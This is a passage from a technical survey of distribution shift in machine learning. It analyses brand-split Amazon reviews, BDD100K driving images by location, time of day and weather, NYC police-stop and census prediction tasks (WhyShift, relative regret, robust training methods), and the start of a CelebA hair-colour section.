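*Adversarial Learning of Poisson Factorisation Model for Gauging Brand Sentiment* (2021) did not test any shift, but its list of 45 brands, many of them in cosmetics and grooming, gives an idea of the raw material:

| Brand | Reviews | Average stars | Share with five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,103 | 3.48 | 41% |
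| SilcSkin | 710 | 4.05 | 56% |
| Philips Norelco | 12,427 | 4.03 | 52% |
| Avalon Organics | 1,066 | 4.15 | 63% |

The entry "General" may not be a brand. The number of reviews per brand varies widely, even among these brands, which have enough reviews to make a list. A whole shop would also include many brands with only a handful of reviews each. At 72% accuracy, the standard error is 0.4 points for Philips Norelco and 1.7 points for SilcSkin, and it would be 14 points for a brand with ten reviews. A researcher would probably set a minimum number of reviews per brand, as Koh and colleagues did for reviewers, and also a maximum, so that one large brand doesn't dominate the average.

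The mix of star ratings also differs between brands. A model that ignores the text and always predicts five stars would be right 41% of the time on "General" and 63% on Avalon Organics, so accuracy can differ by 22 points without any change in language. Sampling equal numbers of each star rating from every brand would remove this effect. Chang and colleagues sampled equal numbers of positive and negative reviews for their category and year splits.

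The hardest problem is that brand overlaps with other attributes. If a company makes only shampoo, holding out its brand also changes the share of shampoo reviews. Brands also differ in price, and people may write differently about a $10 razor and a $200 one. The best remedy is to choose the target brands at random within each category and price range, so that source and target contain similar products at similar prices. Some people will have reviewed brands in both source and target. If they are kept, the split tests new brands with partly familiar reviewers, but removing them changes both brand and reviewer at once.

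Brand names also appear in the reviews, so a model may learn to associate a certain name with low ratings. This correlation is spurious if a new product by the same company turns out to be good, and it does not help with brands absent from the training data. To measure the effect of this shortcut, a researcher could replace all brand names with a neutral word, retrain the model, and compare the loss on new brands with and without the names.

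Finally, the loss needs a reference score. Philips Norelco has enough reviews to train a second model on, say, 10,000 of them and test both models on the remaining 2,427, provided the model trained on other brands also gets only 10,000 reviews. SilcSkin has 710 reviews, which is too few for this, so the researcher would have to pool many small brands or rely on the random assignment to make source and target equally hard.

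## Berkeley DeepDrive images split by location and time of day

A company that develops driving software in one city will want to know whether it works in another city and after dark. Researchers can test both with BDD100K (Berkeley DeepDrive 100K), because driving images come with a place and a time. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes the dataset as 100,000 videos with GPS data, each about 40 seconds long, from more than 50,000 trips in the United States, including New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Tens of thousands of drivers contributed recordings.

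Most experiments on BDD100K use its still images, and 69,863 of these in the training set and 10,000 in the validation set have public labels. Each image has tags for weather, scene (such as city street, highway or tunnel) and time of day. Annotators also drew boxes around objects in ten categories, which *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026) lists as bikes, buses, cars, motorcycles, persons, riders, traffic lights, traffic signs, trains and trucks.

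The tags are far from independent. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) gives these counts for the training images:

| Weather tag | Daytime | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12,454 | 22,884 |
| Overcast | 7,551 | 72 |
| Undefined | 7,029 | 442 |
| Partly cloudy | 4,262 | 49 |
| Snowy | 2,862 | 2,249 |
| Rainy | 2,522 | 2,208 |
| Foggy | 48 | 67 |

About 82% of the night images have the tag "clear", compared with 34% of the daytime images. Nights are probably not that much clearer than days. Clouds are hard to see in the dark, so annotators may have chosen "clear" for many cloudy nights. A researcher who trains on clear images and tests on overcast ones also moves from mostly night images to almost only daytime ones.

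### Nine yes-or-no labels

Koh and colleagues turned the boxes into a classification task. They left out trains and labelled each image by whether it contains each of nine categories: bicycles, buses, cars, motorcycles, pedestrians, riders, traffic lights, traffic signs and trucks. An image of six parked cars and a traffic light gets "yes" for cars and traffic lights and "no" for the other seven categories. The labels do not include the number of objects or their positions. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the nine labels.

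Koh and colleagues built two splits for this task and trained models with ERM on each:

| | Location split | Time-of-day split |
|---|---|---|
| Source | New York | all times of day |
| Target | California | everything except daytime |
| Training images | 53,277 | 64,993 |
| Validation images (source) | 9,834 | 4,860 |
| Test images (target) | 9,477 | 4,742 |
| Accuracy on the source | 87.9% | 87.1% |
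| Accuracy on the target | 86.9% | 89.7% |

The location split tests domain generalisation, since the training set contains no images from California. The time-of-day split is a mild subpopulation shift, in which the share of non-daytime images rises from about 47% in the training set to 100% in the test set. Of the test images, 3,929 show night, 778 show dawn or dusk, and 35 have no definite time tag.

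Both comparisons are train-to-train, so the differences also reflect how hard the target images are. With 9,477 test images, the standard error of the average accuracy is at most about 0.35 points, so the small 1-point drop in California is probably real.

The gain of 2.6 points on non-daytime images looks odd until one works out what it implies for daytime images. If non-daytime images are equally hard in the validation and test sets, the model's daytime accuracy must satisfy

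87.1 ≈ 0.53 × (daytime accuracy) + 0.47 × 89.7,

which gives about 85%. The model thus seems to do about 5 points better in the dark than in daylight.

One likely reason is that night images contain fewer objects. *Robust Object Detection via Instance-Level Temporal Cycle Confusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses BDD100K videos with boxes in every frame, and its counts work out at about 12 boxes per frame in the daytime training videos and 8 in the night ones. If fewer categories are present at night, "no" is more often the right answer, and a model can score well by predicting "no" when it is unsure. Annotators also can't label objects hidden by the dark. If neither the annotator nor the model can detect a pedestrian in dark clothes, the label is "no" and the model's answer of "no" is scored as correct.

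The average over nine labels can also hide failures on rare objects. If motorcycles appear in 3% of images, a model that never detects one still gets 97% on that label, and the failure lowers the nine-label average by only a third of a point. The 1-point drop in California could be a drop of 1 point on every label or of 9 points on a single one. Koh and colleagues report only the average. Reporting the share of objects the model finds and the share of its "yes" answers that are right, for each label, would distinguish these cases.

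### Object detection at night

In object detection, a model must draw a box around every object and name its category. Researchers compare each box with the annotator's box by *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. *Average precision* (AP) summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are wrong. A box counts as correct for AP50 if its IoU is at least 0.5, and for AP75 if it is at least 0.75. Plain AP is the average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

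Wang and colleagues divided the BDD100K videos into day and night, trained a detector called Faster R-CNN on one part and tested it on the other:

| | Day to night | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 17.84 | 19.14 |
| AP50 | 31.35 | 33.04 |
| AP75 | 17.68 | 19.16 |
| AP, small objects | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| AP, medium objects | 16.15 | 21.42 |
| AP, large objects | 35.56 | 40.34 |

The detector trained on night images did better on day images than the day-trained detector did on night images, despite having only about half as many training boxes (895,000 compared with 1.82 million). Either day images are easier for a detector, or training on night images transfers better to day than the reverse. The overall difference of 1.3 points is small, and the night test set has only 71 videos, whose frames resemble each other. The differences of around 5 points each for medium and large objects are more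 convincing.

These scores do not measure how much either shift lowers performance. That would require comparing the day-trained detector with a night-trained one on the same night images. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026), which translates daytime images into artificial night images for training, uses a detector trained on 36,728 real daytime images as its lower bound and one trained on 27,971 real night images as its upper bound. Some of the older translation methods in its comparison produced detectors that scored below the lower bound, so adding their artificial night images gave worse results than training on daytime images alone.

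The two reference detectors there were trained on different amounts of data, which could make the performance drop from the shift look smaller than it is. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) avoids this problem by selecting 27,971 images for each of its day and night detectors and testing on 3,929 images from each time of day. BDD100K has enough night images to make this possible.

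Detectors trained on other datasets also have trouble with BDD100K's night images. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes these images as much darker, with harsh bright lights and a low dynamic range. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) shows examples in which detectors transfer well to BDD100K's daylight city scenes but do worse at night and in glare. These are selected pictures, so they don't measure how much worse the detectors do overall.

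### Weather

Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, report AP50 for each weather tag. Their detector, GLIP-T, takes category names as text, so they could test it before and after training on BDD100K:

| Weather tag | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Partly cloudy | 43.4 | 71.3 |
| Overcast | 47.4 | 77.4 |
| Rainy | 41.7 | 71.0 |
| Snowy | 43.7 | 72.7 |
| Foggy | 46.6 | 69.5 |
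| All images | 31.4 | 66.4 |

Rain and snow seem to have little effect on the detector. It does about as well on rainy and snowy images as on partly cloudy ones, even though about 40% of the rainy and snowy images were taken at night and almost none of the partly cloudy ones were. The foggy scores are unreliable because the validation set has only about a dozen foggy images.

The score for all images is lower than the score for every weather tag in the table, which is harder to explain. "All images" also includes the clear and undefined images, and most of the clear ones show night. But darkness can't be the whole explanation, since night images are about as common among the rainy and snowy images as in the validation set overall. Part of the difference may also come from how AP combines subsets of images, since it is not a simple average over them.

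Training on BDD100K raised the detector's score on that dataset's rainy images by 29 points, but lowered its scores on DAWN, a separate collection of driving images in bad weather. There, the score fell from 40.5 to 36.4 for rainy images and from 32.6 to 31.6 for foggy ones. DAWN's scores use a stricter form of AP, so only the direction of the changes is comparable. The detector seems to have learned BDD100K's rain together with its roads, cameras and way of drawing boxes. A good score on images tagged "rainy" in one collection is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector handles rain elsewhere.

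### Recognising a car and drawing its box

Koh and colleagues' results differed from earlier work. Dai and Van Gool (2018) found worse performance on non-daytime images in segmentation, where a model assigns every pixel to a category, and Yu and colleagues (2020) found the same for detection on BDD100K. Koh and colleagues cite both papers and attribute the difference to the task, since at night it is probably easier to recognise a car from its tail lights than to draw an accurate box around it.

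Predicting presence is also easier than detection because the model needs to recognise only one object. If a street has ten cars, a model that recognises only the nearest one still correctly predicts that a car is present, while a detector that finds only the nearest one misses 90% of the cars. Wang and colleagues' day-to-night detector reached an AP of 35.56 on large objects but only 4.92 on small ones, so needing only the easiest object in each image makes the task much easier.

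There is less evidence that darkness makes it especially hard to draw the box accurately. If it did, scores should fall more steeply on night images than on daytime images when a tighter fit is required. But in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, AP75 is 56% of AP50 on night images and 58% on daytime images. This is only a rough check because the detectors had different training data, but it suggests that finding the objects at all is the larger problem.

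Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, tested naming and locating separately. They cut images with one main object each out of BDD100K and trained one network to name the object and another to draw its box. They then tested both networks on similar cutouts from KITTI, which was recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany with different cameras. For one network type, ConvNeXt-Tiny, accuracy on cars and pedestrians rose from 95.1% on BDD100K to 96.5% on KITTI, while the average IoU fell from 0.858 to 0.832, much more than the variation between training runs (about 0.003). This fits Koh and colleagues' account, since the same shift made the boxes worse without harming naming. However, the BDD100K IoU covers all seven categories in the cutouts, while the KITTI IoU covers only cars and pedestrians, so part of the drop may come from the change of categories.

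By contrast, when Diet and colleagues added heavy artificial rain to the BDD100K cutouts, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 72.9% and IoU from 0.858 to 0.769. The share of wrong names rose more than fivefold, while the share of non-overlapping area (1 minus IoU) rose by about 60%. Whether naming an object is the more robust task therefore depends on the shift. Artificial rain also did far more harm than BDD100K's real rainy images did in Pathak and colleagues' results, although the tasks and models differ.

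The contrast between presence and detection could also come from the training data. Koh and colleagues trained on a mixture that was almost half non-daytime, while Wang and colleagues trained on daytime alone and tested on night, so the experiments differ in whether the model had seen night images as well as in the task. A cleaner test would train a single detector on daytime images and use it for both tasks, counting a category as present whenever the detector draws a confident box for it. Presence accuracy and AP could then be computed on the same night images. Repeating this with a mixed training set would show how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the training data.

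### What the location tag stands for

The model's input doesn't include the location, so if it does worse on images from California than on images from New York, the images themselves must differ in some way. Diet and colleagues mention regional differences in traffic signs, vehicle types, emergency signals and road layouts. The light, weather, cameras and drivers may also differ.

The location split changes light, weather and roads all at once, but a researcher can use the other tags to hold some of these fixed. Comparing only clear daytime images of city streets from both states would remove most of the difference in light and weather and some of the difference in roads, but it would also leave a smaller sample. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* studies how well detectors find people in six groups of images, made by combining three scenes with day and night.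 It requires at least 200 images and 500 persons for a test group, and only three of the six groups qualify (city streets by day and by night, and residential areas by day). Splitting the groups further by location and weather would make them even smaller.

No tag describes the design of traffic signs, but scores for each label could help show whether it affects accuracy. If accuracy dropped mainly for traffic signs but not for cars, that would suggest the design of the signs was the cause. If it dropped for every label, a difference in cameras or light would be more plausible.

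Drivers are harder to separate from location, because most people presumably recorded in only one region. Many trips also supplied more than one video, so if Koh and colleagues chose their New York validation images at random, some may come from a trip that is also in the training set, with the same windscreen and similar streets. The score of 87.9% would then be slightly too high for new drivers in New York, and some of the 1-point drop would come from the change of drivers. Holding out whole trips within New York would measure this, much as they held out whole reviewers in the Amazon data.

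The camera used to record training data can affect a detector's performance even when the location stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained detectors on recordings from Waymo, a company that puts several cameras on each of its cars, and tested them on BDD100K's night videos. Detectors reached an AP of 10.07 when trained on the front-left camera and 8.65 when trained on the front-right. If drivers in New York and California tend to mount their cameras differently, the location split also includes that difference.

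The split also has only one source location, New York, whereas Wiles and colleagues require at least two. Its only target is California, so it gives a single comparison between two places and can't be used to measure how much accuracy would vary across, say, twenty states.

### What a null result licenses

Koh and colleagues left both driving splits out of their main benchmark because neither caused a substantial drop in performance. The results still suggest that someone who uses about 50,000 labelled images from New York to train a model to recognise common objects in Californian street scenes can expect to lose about a point of average accuracy.

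The time-of-day result shows only that a model trained on a roughly equal mixture of daytime and non-daytime images recognises the presence of objects well at night. It is of little use to a company with only daytime recordings, because its model would face domain generalisation rather than a change in proportions. For a company that needs to know where a pedestrian is, the detection results are more relevant.

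The shift may be harmful even if the raw gap for the presence task is also near zero, because California might be easier, for example because its streets are wider or its light is better. To check, a researcher could set aside 2,000 of the Californian images for testing, train one model on the other 7,477 and another on 7,477 images from New York, and compare them on the test images. This would measure the effect of location with 7,477 training images, which may differ from the effect with 53,277.

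*Assessing Domain Gap for Continual Domain Adaptation in Object Detection* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measures how much images have changed by comparing the internal features that a detector computes for source and target images, which requires no labels. The distance between the two sets of features correlates with detection accuracy, and the paper proposes retraining a detector only when the distance is large. This may save effort for a detector whose surroundings change with the hour and the season. But night images look very different from daytime images whatever the task, and in the presence task of Koh and colleagues accuracy was higher on the night images. The distance therefore has to be checked against labelled results for each new task before anyone uses it to decide that a shift is harmless.

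## Police stops and census records split by group and place

Police forms and census questionnaires record people's race, sex and place of residence, so researchers can split these records by group and place, as they do with reviews and driving images. Differences in model performance between groups are often much larger than the one-point gap between New York and California in the driving data. A large difference does not always mean that the model needs other training data. In New York's records of police stops, a model does far worse on Black than on white pedestrians, and training it only on Black pedestrians does not help. In US census data, however, a model trained on Californian incomes makes many mistakes in Puerto Rico that a very simple local rule would avoid.

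### Stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon

Police officers in New York fill in a form after they stop a pedestrian. Koh and colleagues use Goel and colleagues' 2016 version of the forms from 2009 to 2012 for stops on suspicion of criminal possession of a weapon. Their logistic regression predicts whether the officer found a weapon, which happened in 3.5% of the stops. The inputs are 29 facts that the officer could observe beforehand, such as whether a radio call prompted the stop, whether the officer wore a uniform, and the reasons for suspicion. One split is by race, which is not an input, and another is by borough. Every group occurs in both training and test data, so these are subpopulation shifts.

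Accuracy is a poor score here because a model that never predicts a weapon is right 96.5% of the time. Koh and colleagues instead rank the test stops by the predicted probability of a weapon and flag stops from the top until they have caught 60% of all weapons. The score for a group is its *precision*, the share of its flagged stops in which the officer found a weapon. They use this measure because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires reasonable suspicion for a stop, and stops that very rarely turn up a weapon may violate it.

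| Training data | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 0.135 | 0.183 | 0.362 |
| Black pedestrians only | 0.131 | 0.174 | 0.360 |

| Training data | Bronx | Brooklyn | Manhattan | Queens | Staten Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boroughs | 0.075 | 0.162 | 0.224 | 0.168 | 0.107 |
| Bronx only | 0.074 | 0.158 | 0.207 | 0.157 | 0.105 |

Among the stops flagged by the model trained on everyone, officers had found a weapon in about one in seven stops of Black pedestrians and more than one in three stops of white pedestrians. Black pedestrians account for 155,929 of the 241,964 training stops (64%), so the gap can't be due to having too few of them in the training data, which people often suspect when a model does worse on one group.

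Koh and colleagues also used a test-to-test comparison to check the effect of the training data. The two models in each table were trained on the same number of stops and differ only in whose stops those were. If the model trained on mixed data had learned patterns that don't hold for Black pedestrians, the model trained only on Black pedestrians should have done better on them, but its precision was 0.004 lower. Koh and colleagues conclude that the outcome is probably noisier for some groups and that better predictions may require more features. They did not try group DRO because training on the Bronx alone already gives the Bronx all the weight, and it did not help.

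A low precision may simply mean that weapons are rarer among the people stopped. Suppose that in every group the model flags 60% of the people who carry a weapon and 10% of those who don't. If a share π of a group's stopped pedestrians carry one, then

precision = 0.6π / (0.6π + 0.1(1 − π)),

which is 0.16 for π = 3% and 0.40 for π = 10%. Different weapon rates could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between Black and white pedestrians, for example if officers stop members of one group on weaker grounds. No choice of training data would remove such a gap.

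The experiment doesn't rule out conditional shift either, because precision at a fixed recall depends on how the model ranks the stops, not on the probabilities themselves. Suppose a form implies a 12% chance of a weapon in Manhattan and 4% in the Bronx, and the chances for all other forms shrink in the same way. P(y | x) then differs between the boroughs, but a model trained on the Bronx would rank the Bronx stops in the same order as before and gain nothing. So Bronx stops don't seem to require a different ranking, at least not one that a logistic regression could learn, but the same form may still imply different chances of a weapon in different boroughs.

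The comparison is also inexact because the threshold for flagging depends on all groups together. If a model trained on Black pedestrians ranks the other groups badly, it has to flag more stops overall, which can lower its precision for Black pedestrians too. This effect is probably small, since precision for the other groups hardly changed. A more serious problem is that the training stops date from 2009 and 2010 and the test stops from 2011 and 2012. If police practice changed in between, training on more recent stops of Black pedestrians might have helped more.

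The published dataset sizes contain errors. According to the text, the models for the race split trained on 155,929 stops and those for the borough split on 69,129, but the captions of the two results tables swap these numbers. The text is more plausible because its numbers for the race and borough splits match the counts of Black and Bronx pedestrians, respectively, in the training data. The training, validation and test sets add up to 592,319 stops, but the stated total is 506,283. Neither problem affects the comparison within a table, because both models have the same amount of data.

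### Relative regret

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, introduced WhyShift, a collection of shifts in tabular data with a diagnosis of what changes in each. They measure the damage from training on the wrong distribution by *relative regret*:

relative regret = (error of the source-trained model on the target) / (lowest error of any model of that type on the target) − 1

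A relative regret of 0 means that no model of the same type would do better on the target. At 100%, the source-trained model makes twice as many mistakes there as the best model of that type. Like a test-to-test comparison, the measure keeps the test data fixed, but it expresses the drop in performance as a ratio.

One of the WhyShift tasks is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from nine census variables, including education, occupation and weekly working hours. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gets 81.4% of Californians right after training in California, but only 71.7% of Puerto Ricans. Its error in Puerto Rico is therefore 28.3%. Yet 89.4% of the Puerto Ricans in the data do not earn more than $50,000, so a model that answers "no" for everyone has an error of just 10.6%. The lowest possible error is at most that, so the relative regret is at least

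28.3 / 10.6 − 1 ≈ 1.67,

or 167%.

The model trained in California is 9.7 points less accurate in Puerto Rico, but this gap leaves out much of the damage because Puerto Rican incomes are easier to predict. Only 10.6% of the Puerto Ricans earn more than $50,000, so predicting that none of them do would be 89.4% accurate. The California model is 71.7% accurate there, which is at least 17.7 points below what is achievable. About 41% of the Californians earn more than $50,000 and, as expected, the model predicts high incomes too often in Puerto Rico. Even if it missed every high earner there, this would explain only 10.6 points of its 28.3% error. The remaining errors must be lower earners whom it classifies as high earners.

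Relative regret is a ratio, so it can look large when the best possible error is small. An error of 2% where 1% was possible gives a regret of 100%, while an error of 30% where 20% was possible gives only 50%, although the second difference affects ten times as many people.

Liu and colleagues also computed relative regret for five datasets that researchers often use to compare demographic groups, including Adult (census incomes) and COMPAS (records of criminal defendants). They used the largest group by sex and race as the source and the smallest as the target. In Adult, for example, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. The regret was small in all five datasets, so training on the smallest group would have improved few of the predictions for that group. Even when regret is small, the model may be less accurate for one group than for the other. In the police data, precision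 was very unequal between groups, but training on the disadvantaged group brought no gain.

### Seven shifts and their causes

WhyShift uses five datasets. Three come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, one covers traffic accidents, and one covers taxi rides. Liu and colleagues examined seven source-target pairs in detail, chosen to represent a wide range of shifts. The table shows how much XGBoost's accuracy dropped from source to target, and how much of that drop they attribute to conditional shift.

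| Prediction | Source → target | Drop (points) | Share from conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Same address a year ago | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
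| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The first drop differs slightly from the 9.7 points above because this table uses the best XGBoost configuration for each pair, not an average over several.

Each share is the part of the drop that the decomposition by Cai and colleagues attributes to conditional shift, divided by the total drop. The decomposition attributes the rest to covariate shift.

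The seven settings contain 169 pairs when all possible targets are included. Among pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, conditional shift accounts for over half of the drop in 87.2% and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs where conditional shift is the main cause, so the exact share is unclear, but all the reported figures are high.

These percentages describe only harmful shifts. An income model trained on Californian data lost more than 5 points in only 14 of the 50 other places, and conditional shift was the larger cause in 13 of them. For traffic accidents, the larger cause varied with the source state. Among pairs with a drop of more than 5 points, it was conditional shift in all seven from Texas, but covariate shift in five of seven from Florida and eight of eleven from Minnesota.

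Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain most of the conditional shift. A photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it, but nine census variables leave out local wages, prices and politics. If these differ between states, people with identical records will have different incomes. Text can also leave out relevant information, as when Amazon reviewers use the same words but give different ratings.

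A large drop in accuracy with little conditional shift does not imply that reweighting the data or retraining the model would help. Liu and colleagues split Californians at age 25 and drew 80% of the source from the younger group and 80% of the target from the older one. XGBoost's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.6%, but it scores 81.4% when trained and tested on Californian workers of all ages, so its score on the target is about what one would expect anyway. Most of the drop is probably because the target is intrinsically harder to predict. Few people under 25 presumably earn more than $50,000, which makes incomes in the younger group easy to predict.

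Conditional shift can also leave the best prediction unchanged. If 60% of people with a given record earn a high income in one state and 90% do in another, P(y | x) differs considerably, but "yes" is the best guess in both. Before deciding what to do, a researcher needs both the decomposition, which helps explain why the error changed, and relative regret, which measures whether another model could do better.

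### Looking for the missing variable

To find where the Californian income model goes wrong, Liu and colleagues trained one model on Californian records and another on Puerto Rican records, weighting both towards the kinds of people common in both places. They then fitted a small decision tree to the differences between the two models' predictions. The differences were largest among college-educated people in fields such as management, business, finance, law and education.

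Liu and colleagues reasoned that many of these jobs require good communication and that Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish. They therefore added English proficiency, which the American Community Survey records but the income dataset omits. XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.8% to 79.7%, and they report that the drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Adding the variable did not significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota, where missing language data is a less likely cause of errors.

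The small remaining drop makes the repair look more complete than it is. An accuracy of 79.7% is still almost 10 points below that of a model that answers "no" for every Puerto Rican, and the relative regret is at least 20.3 / 10.6 − 1, or about 92%.

It is also unclear whether language explains the difference in incomes. If Californians with poor English tend to earn less, a model given each person's English proficiency will predict fewer high incomes in Puerto Rico. Predicting fewer high incomes there raises accuracy whatever the reason, because nearly 90% of the correct answers are "no". A more convincing test would check whether Californians and Puerto Ricans with the same record, including the same English proficiency, have the same chance of a high income. Liu and colleagues present the case as a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

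Collecting some data from the target is a more direct remedy. Liu and colleagues added 250 Puerto Rican records to 20,000 Californian ones. Across five training methods, this worked better when the 250 records came from the group with the largest differences than when they were chosen at random. But finding that group already requires labelled Puerto Rican records. With small samples, two of the tree-based methods overfitted these records, so Liu and colleagues used a random forest to find the group.

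In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much even fewer target records can help. They used the three census tasks and every ordered pair of 51 places, which gives 3 × 51 × 50 = 7,650 shifts. They wrote each record as text, with phrases such as "The [feature name] is [value]", and had a language model convert the text into a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a small neural network to make predictions from these numbers. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would make up for some of the missing variables.

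Zeng and colleagues counted only shifts where the best method beat the runner-up by more than one point. Without further training on the target, the new method was best in 85% of these shifts for income, 78% for address changes and 45% for public health insurance. After further training on 32 labelled target records, it was best in 86%, 86% and 56%. For health insurance, this training raised performance by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 shifts and 5.4 points over the 500 worst.

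Zeng and colleagues used 64 labelled target records in total, 32 to adapt each model and 32 to choose its settings. For address changes and health insurance, this split worked clearly better than using all 64 to choose settings. This fits the diagnosis of conditional shift, since a model can learn from a few target labels, but not from unlabelled records, that the same record has a different outcome in the target data.

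### Robust training methods

Liu and colleagues compared 22 training algorithms on the seven pairs, including several forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), methods that balance groups or labels, and methods that enforce fairness constraints. For Puerto Rico, the best average accuracy was 73.6%, well below the 89.4% from always answering "no".

Balancing the labels lowered XGBoost's score in Puerto Rico. It scored 71.7% without balancing, 65.9% with weights that gave high and low earners equal influence, and 64.9% after Liu and colleagues discarded records until both labels were equally common. This is probably because high earners make up 41% of the Californian training records but only 10.6% of the records in Puerto Rico, so raising their influence to 50% moves the training data further from the target.

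Group DRO has a similar mismatch. For the census tasks, Liu and colleagues defined its groups by sex, which offers no protection in a place where both men and women earn less with the same education and job. In Puerto Rico, Group DRO scored 71.9% and an ordinary neural network scored 68.9%, but with standard deviations of 3.4 and 2.5 points, this is weak evidence of an advantage.

Other DRO methods choose the worst case from a set of distributions near the training distribution, without predefined groups. One of them also discards some of the examples with the largest errors as possible outliers. It tied for the highest score in Hawaii (78.6%) but had the lowest in Louisiana (59.4%), with a standard deviation of 0.0 in both places. One possible explanation is that the model predicted the same label for nearly everyone, which scores well only where that label is common.

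*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) expands the team's study to 8 datasets, 172 source-target pairs and 45 methods. The team again found that conditional shift is the most common kind and that robust methods do no better than standard ones. For DRO, the choice of underlying model and how its settings were selected mattered more than the set of distributions the method guards against. Comparing DRO on a neural network with standard training on decision trees may therefore reveal more about the two kinds of model than about DRO.

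The evidence that conditional shift dominates tabular data comes largely from Hongseok Namkoong and his collaborators. He co-wrote the papers on the decomposition method, both versions of the WhyShift paper and the study with 7,650 shifts. Much of the data also comes from the same census survey. Liu and colleagues note that WhyShift covers only economics and transport and leaves out fields such as medicine. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* provides a broader set of 15 prediction tasks, each with a shift, in areas including healthcare, education and finance. Applying the same decomposition to these tasks would show whether the pattern extends beyond census and traffic records.

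### Source accuracy as a guide to target accuracy

People choosing between models usually have labelled data only from the source, so they pick the model that is most accurate there. This works if models that are more accurate on the source are also more accurate on the target. In 2021 Miller and colleagues found a strong linear relation between source and target accuracy on many shifts. Researchers now call this relation "accuracy on the line".

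Liu and colleagues found a much weaker relation between source and target accuracy where conditional shift was strong. They plotted the target accuracy of all 22 algorithms, with up to 200 configurations each, against source accuracy and fitted a straight line. R², the fraction of the variation in target accuracy that the line explains, was 0.75 for health insurance between 2010 and 2017 and 0.84 for younger and older Californians. In the five pairs where conditional shift caused most of the drop, R² ranged from 0.04 (accidents in Oregon) to 0.51 (taxi rides in Bogotá). The taxi pair had the largest share of conditional shift but also the highest R² of these five, so the share alone does not determine how well the line fits.

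Source accuracy can be misleading. A fairness method that adjusts the predictions of a trained classifier tied for the lowest accuracy of the 22 algorithms in California, the source (77.2%), but had the highest in Puerto Rico, the target (73.6%). The method did not do as well on every target. On taxi rides in Bogotá it scored only 54.3%, while every other algorithm got at least 71%.

Newer work partly contradicts this picture. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests nine foundation models for tables, which learn from many datasets before they see the task at hand. It finds that their source and target performance are related in the same way as in older tabular models. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, report a correlation between ordinary performance and performance after a shift in the available features. They also find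 that the loss in performance grows linearly with the importance of the shifted features.

These findings can be compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, because a correlation depends on which models and shifts are included. Models that perform poorly everywhere can produce a clear upward trend even when source accuracy doesn't help to choose among the good ones. Most of the 22 algorithms in the Puerto Rican comparison have source accuracies between 80% and 81.4%, while their target accuracies range from 64.9% to 73.2%. Even a small labelled sample from the target is more useful for choosing among such similar models than a more precise measurement of source accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that choosing settings on target data substantially improved both DRO and tree-based methods in Puerto Rico, whereas three ways of choosing them on Californian data made little difference.

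## CelebA faces split by hair colour and gender

In New York's police records, a model trained only on the group with the worst predictions did no better on that group. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, giving the worst group more weight raises accuracy on blond men from below 50% to almost 90%. A likely reason is that a photograph usually shows a person's hair colour, while a police form leaves out much of what determines whether an officer finds a weapon.

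CelebA is a 2015 dataset built for research on recognising facial attributes. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) describes it as 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each with 40 true-or-false attributes such as "wearing hat", "pointy nose" and "smiling". The recommended training, validation and test sets contain different people.

Sagawa and colleagues turned this collection into a test of spurious correlation using two of its 40 columns. The model predicts whether a person is blond, and the attribute is whether the person is male. "Non-blond" covers everything else, including brown hair, grey hair and baldness.

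### Four unequal groups

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list the number of images per group. The weights in the table would give all four groups the same total influence on training.

| Group | Training images | Share | Weight per image | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 0.57 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 0.61 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 1.78 | 2,480 |
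| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 29.3 | 180 |

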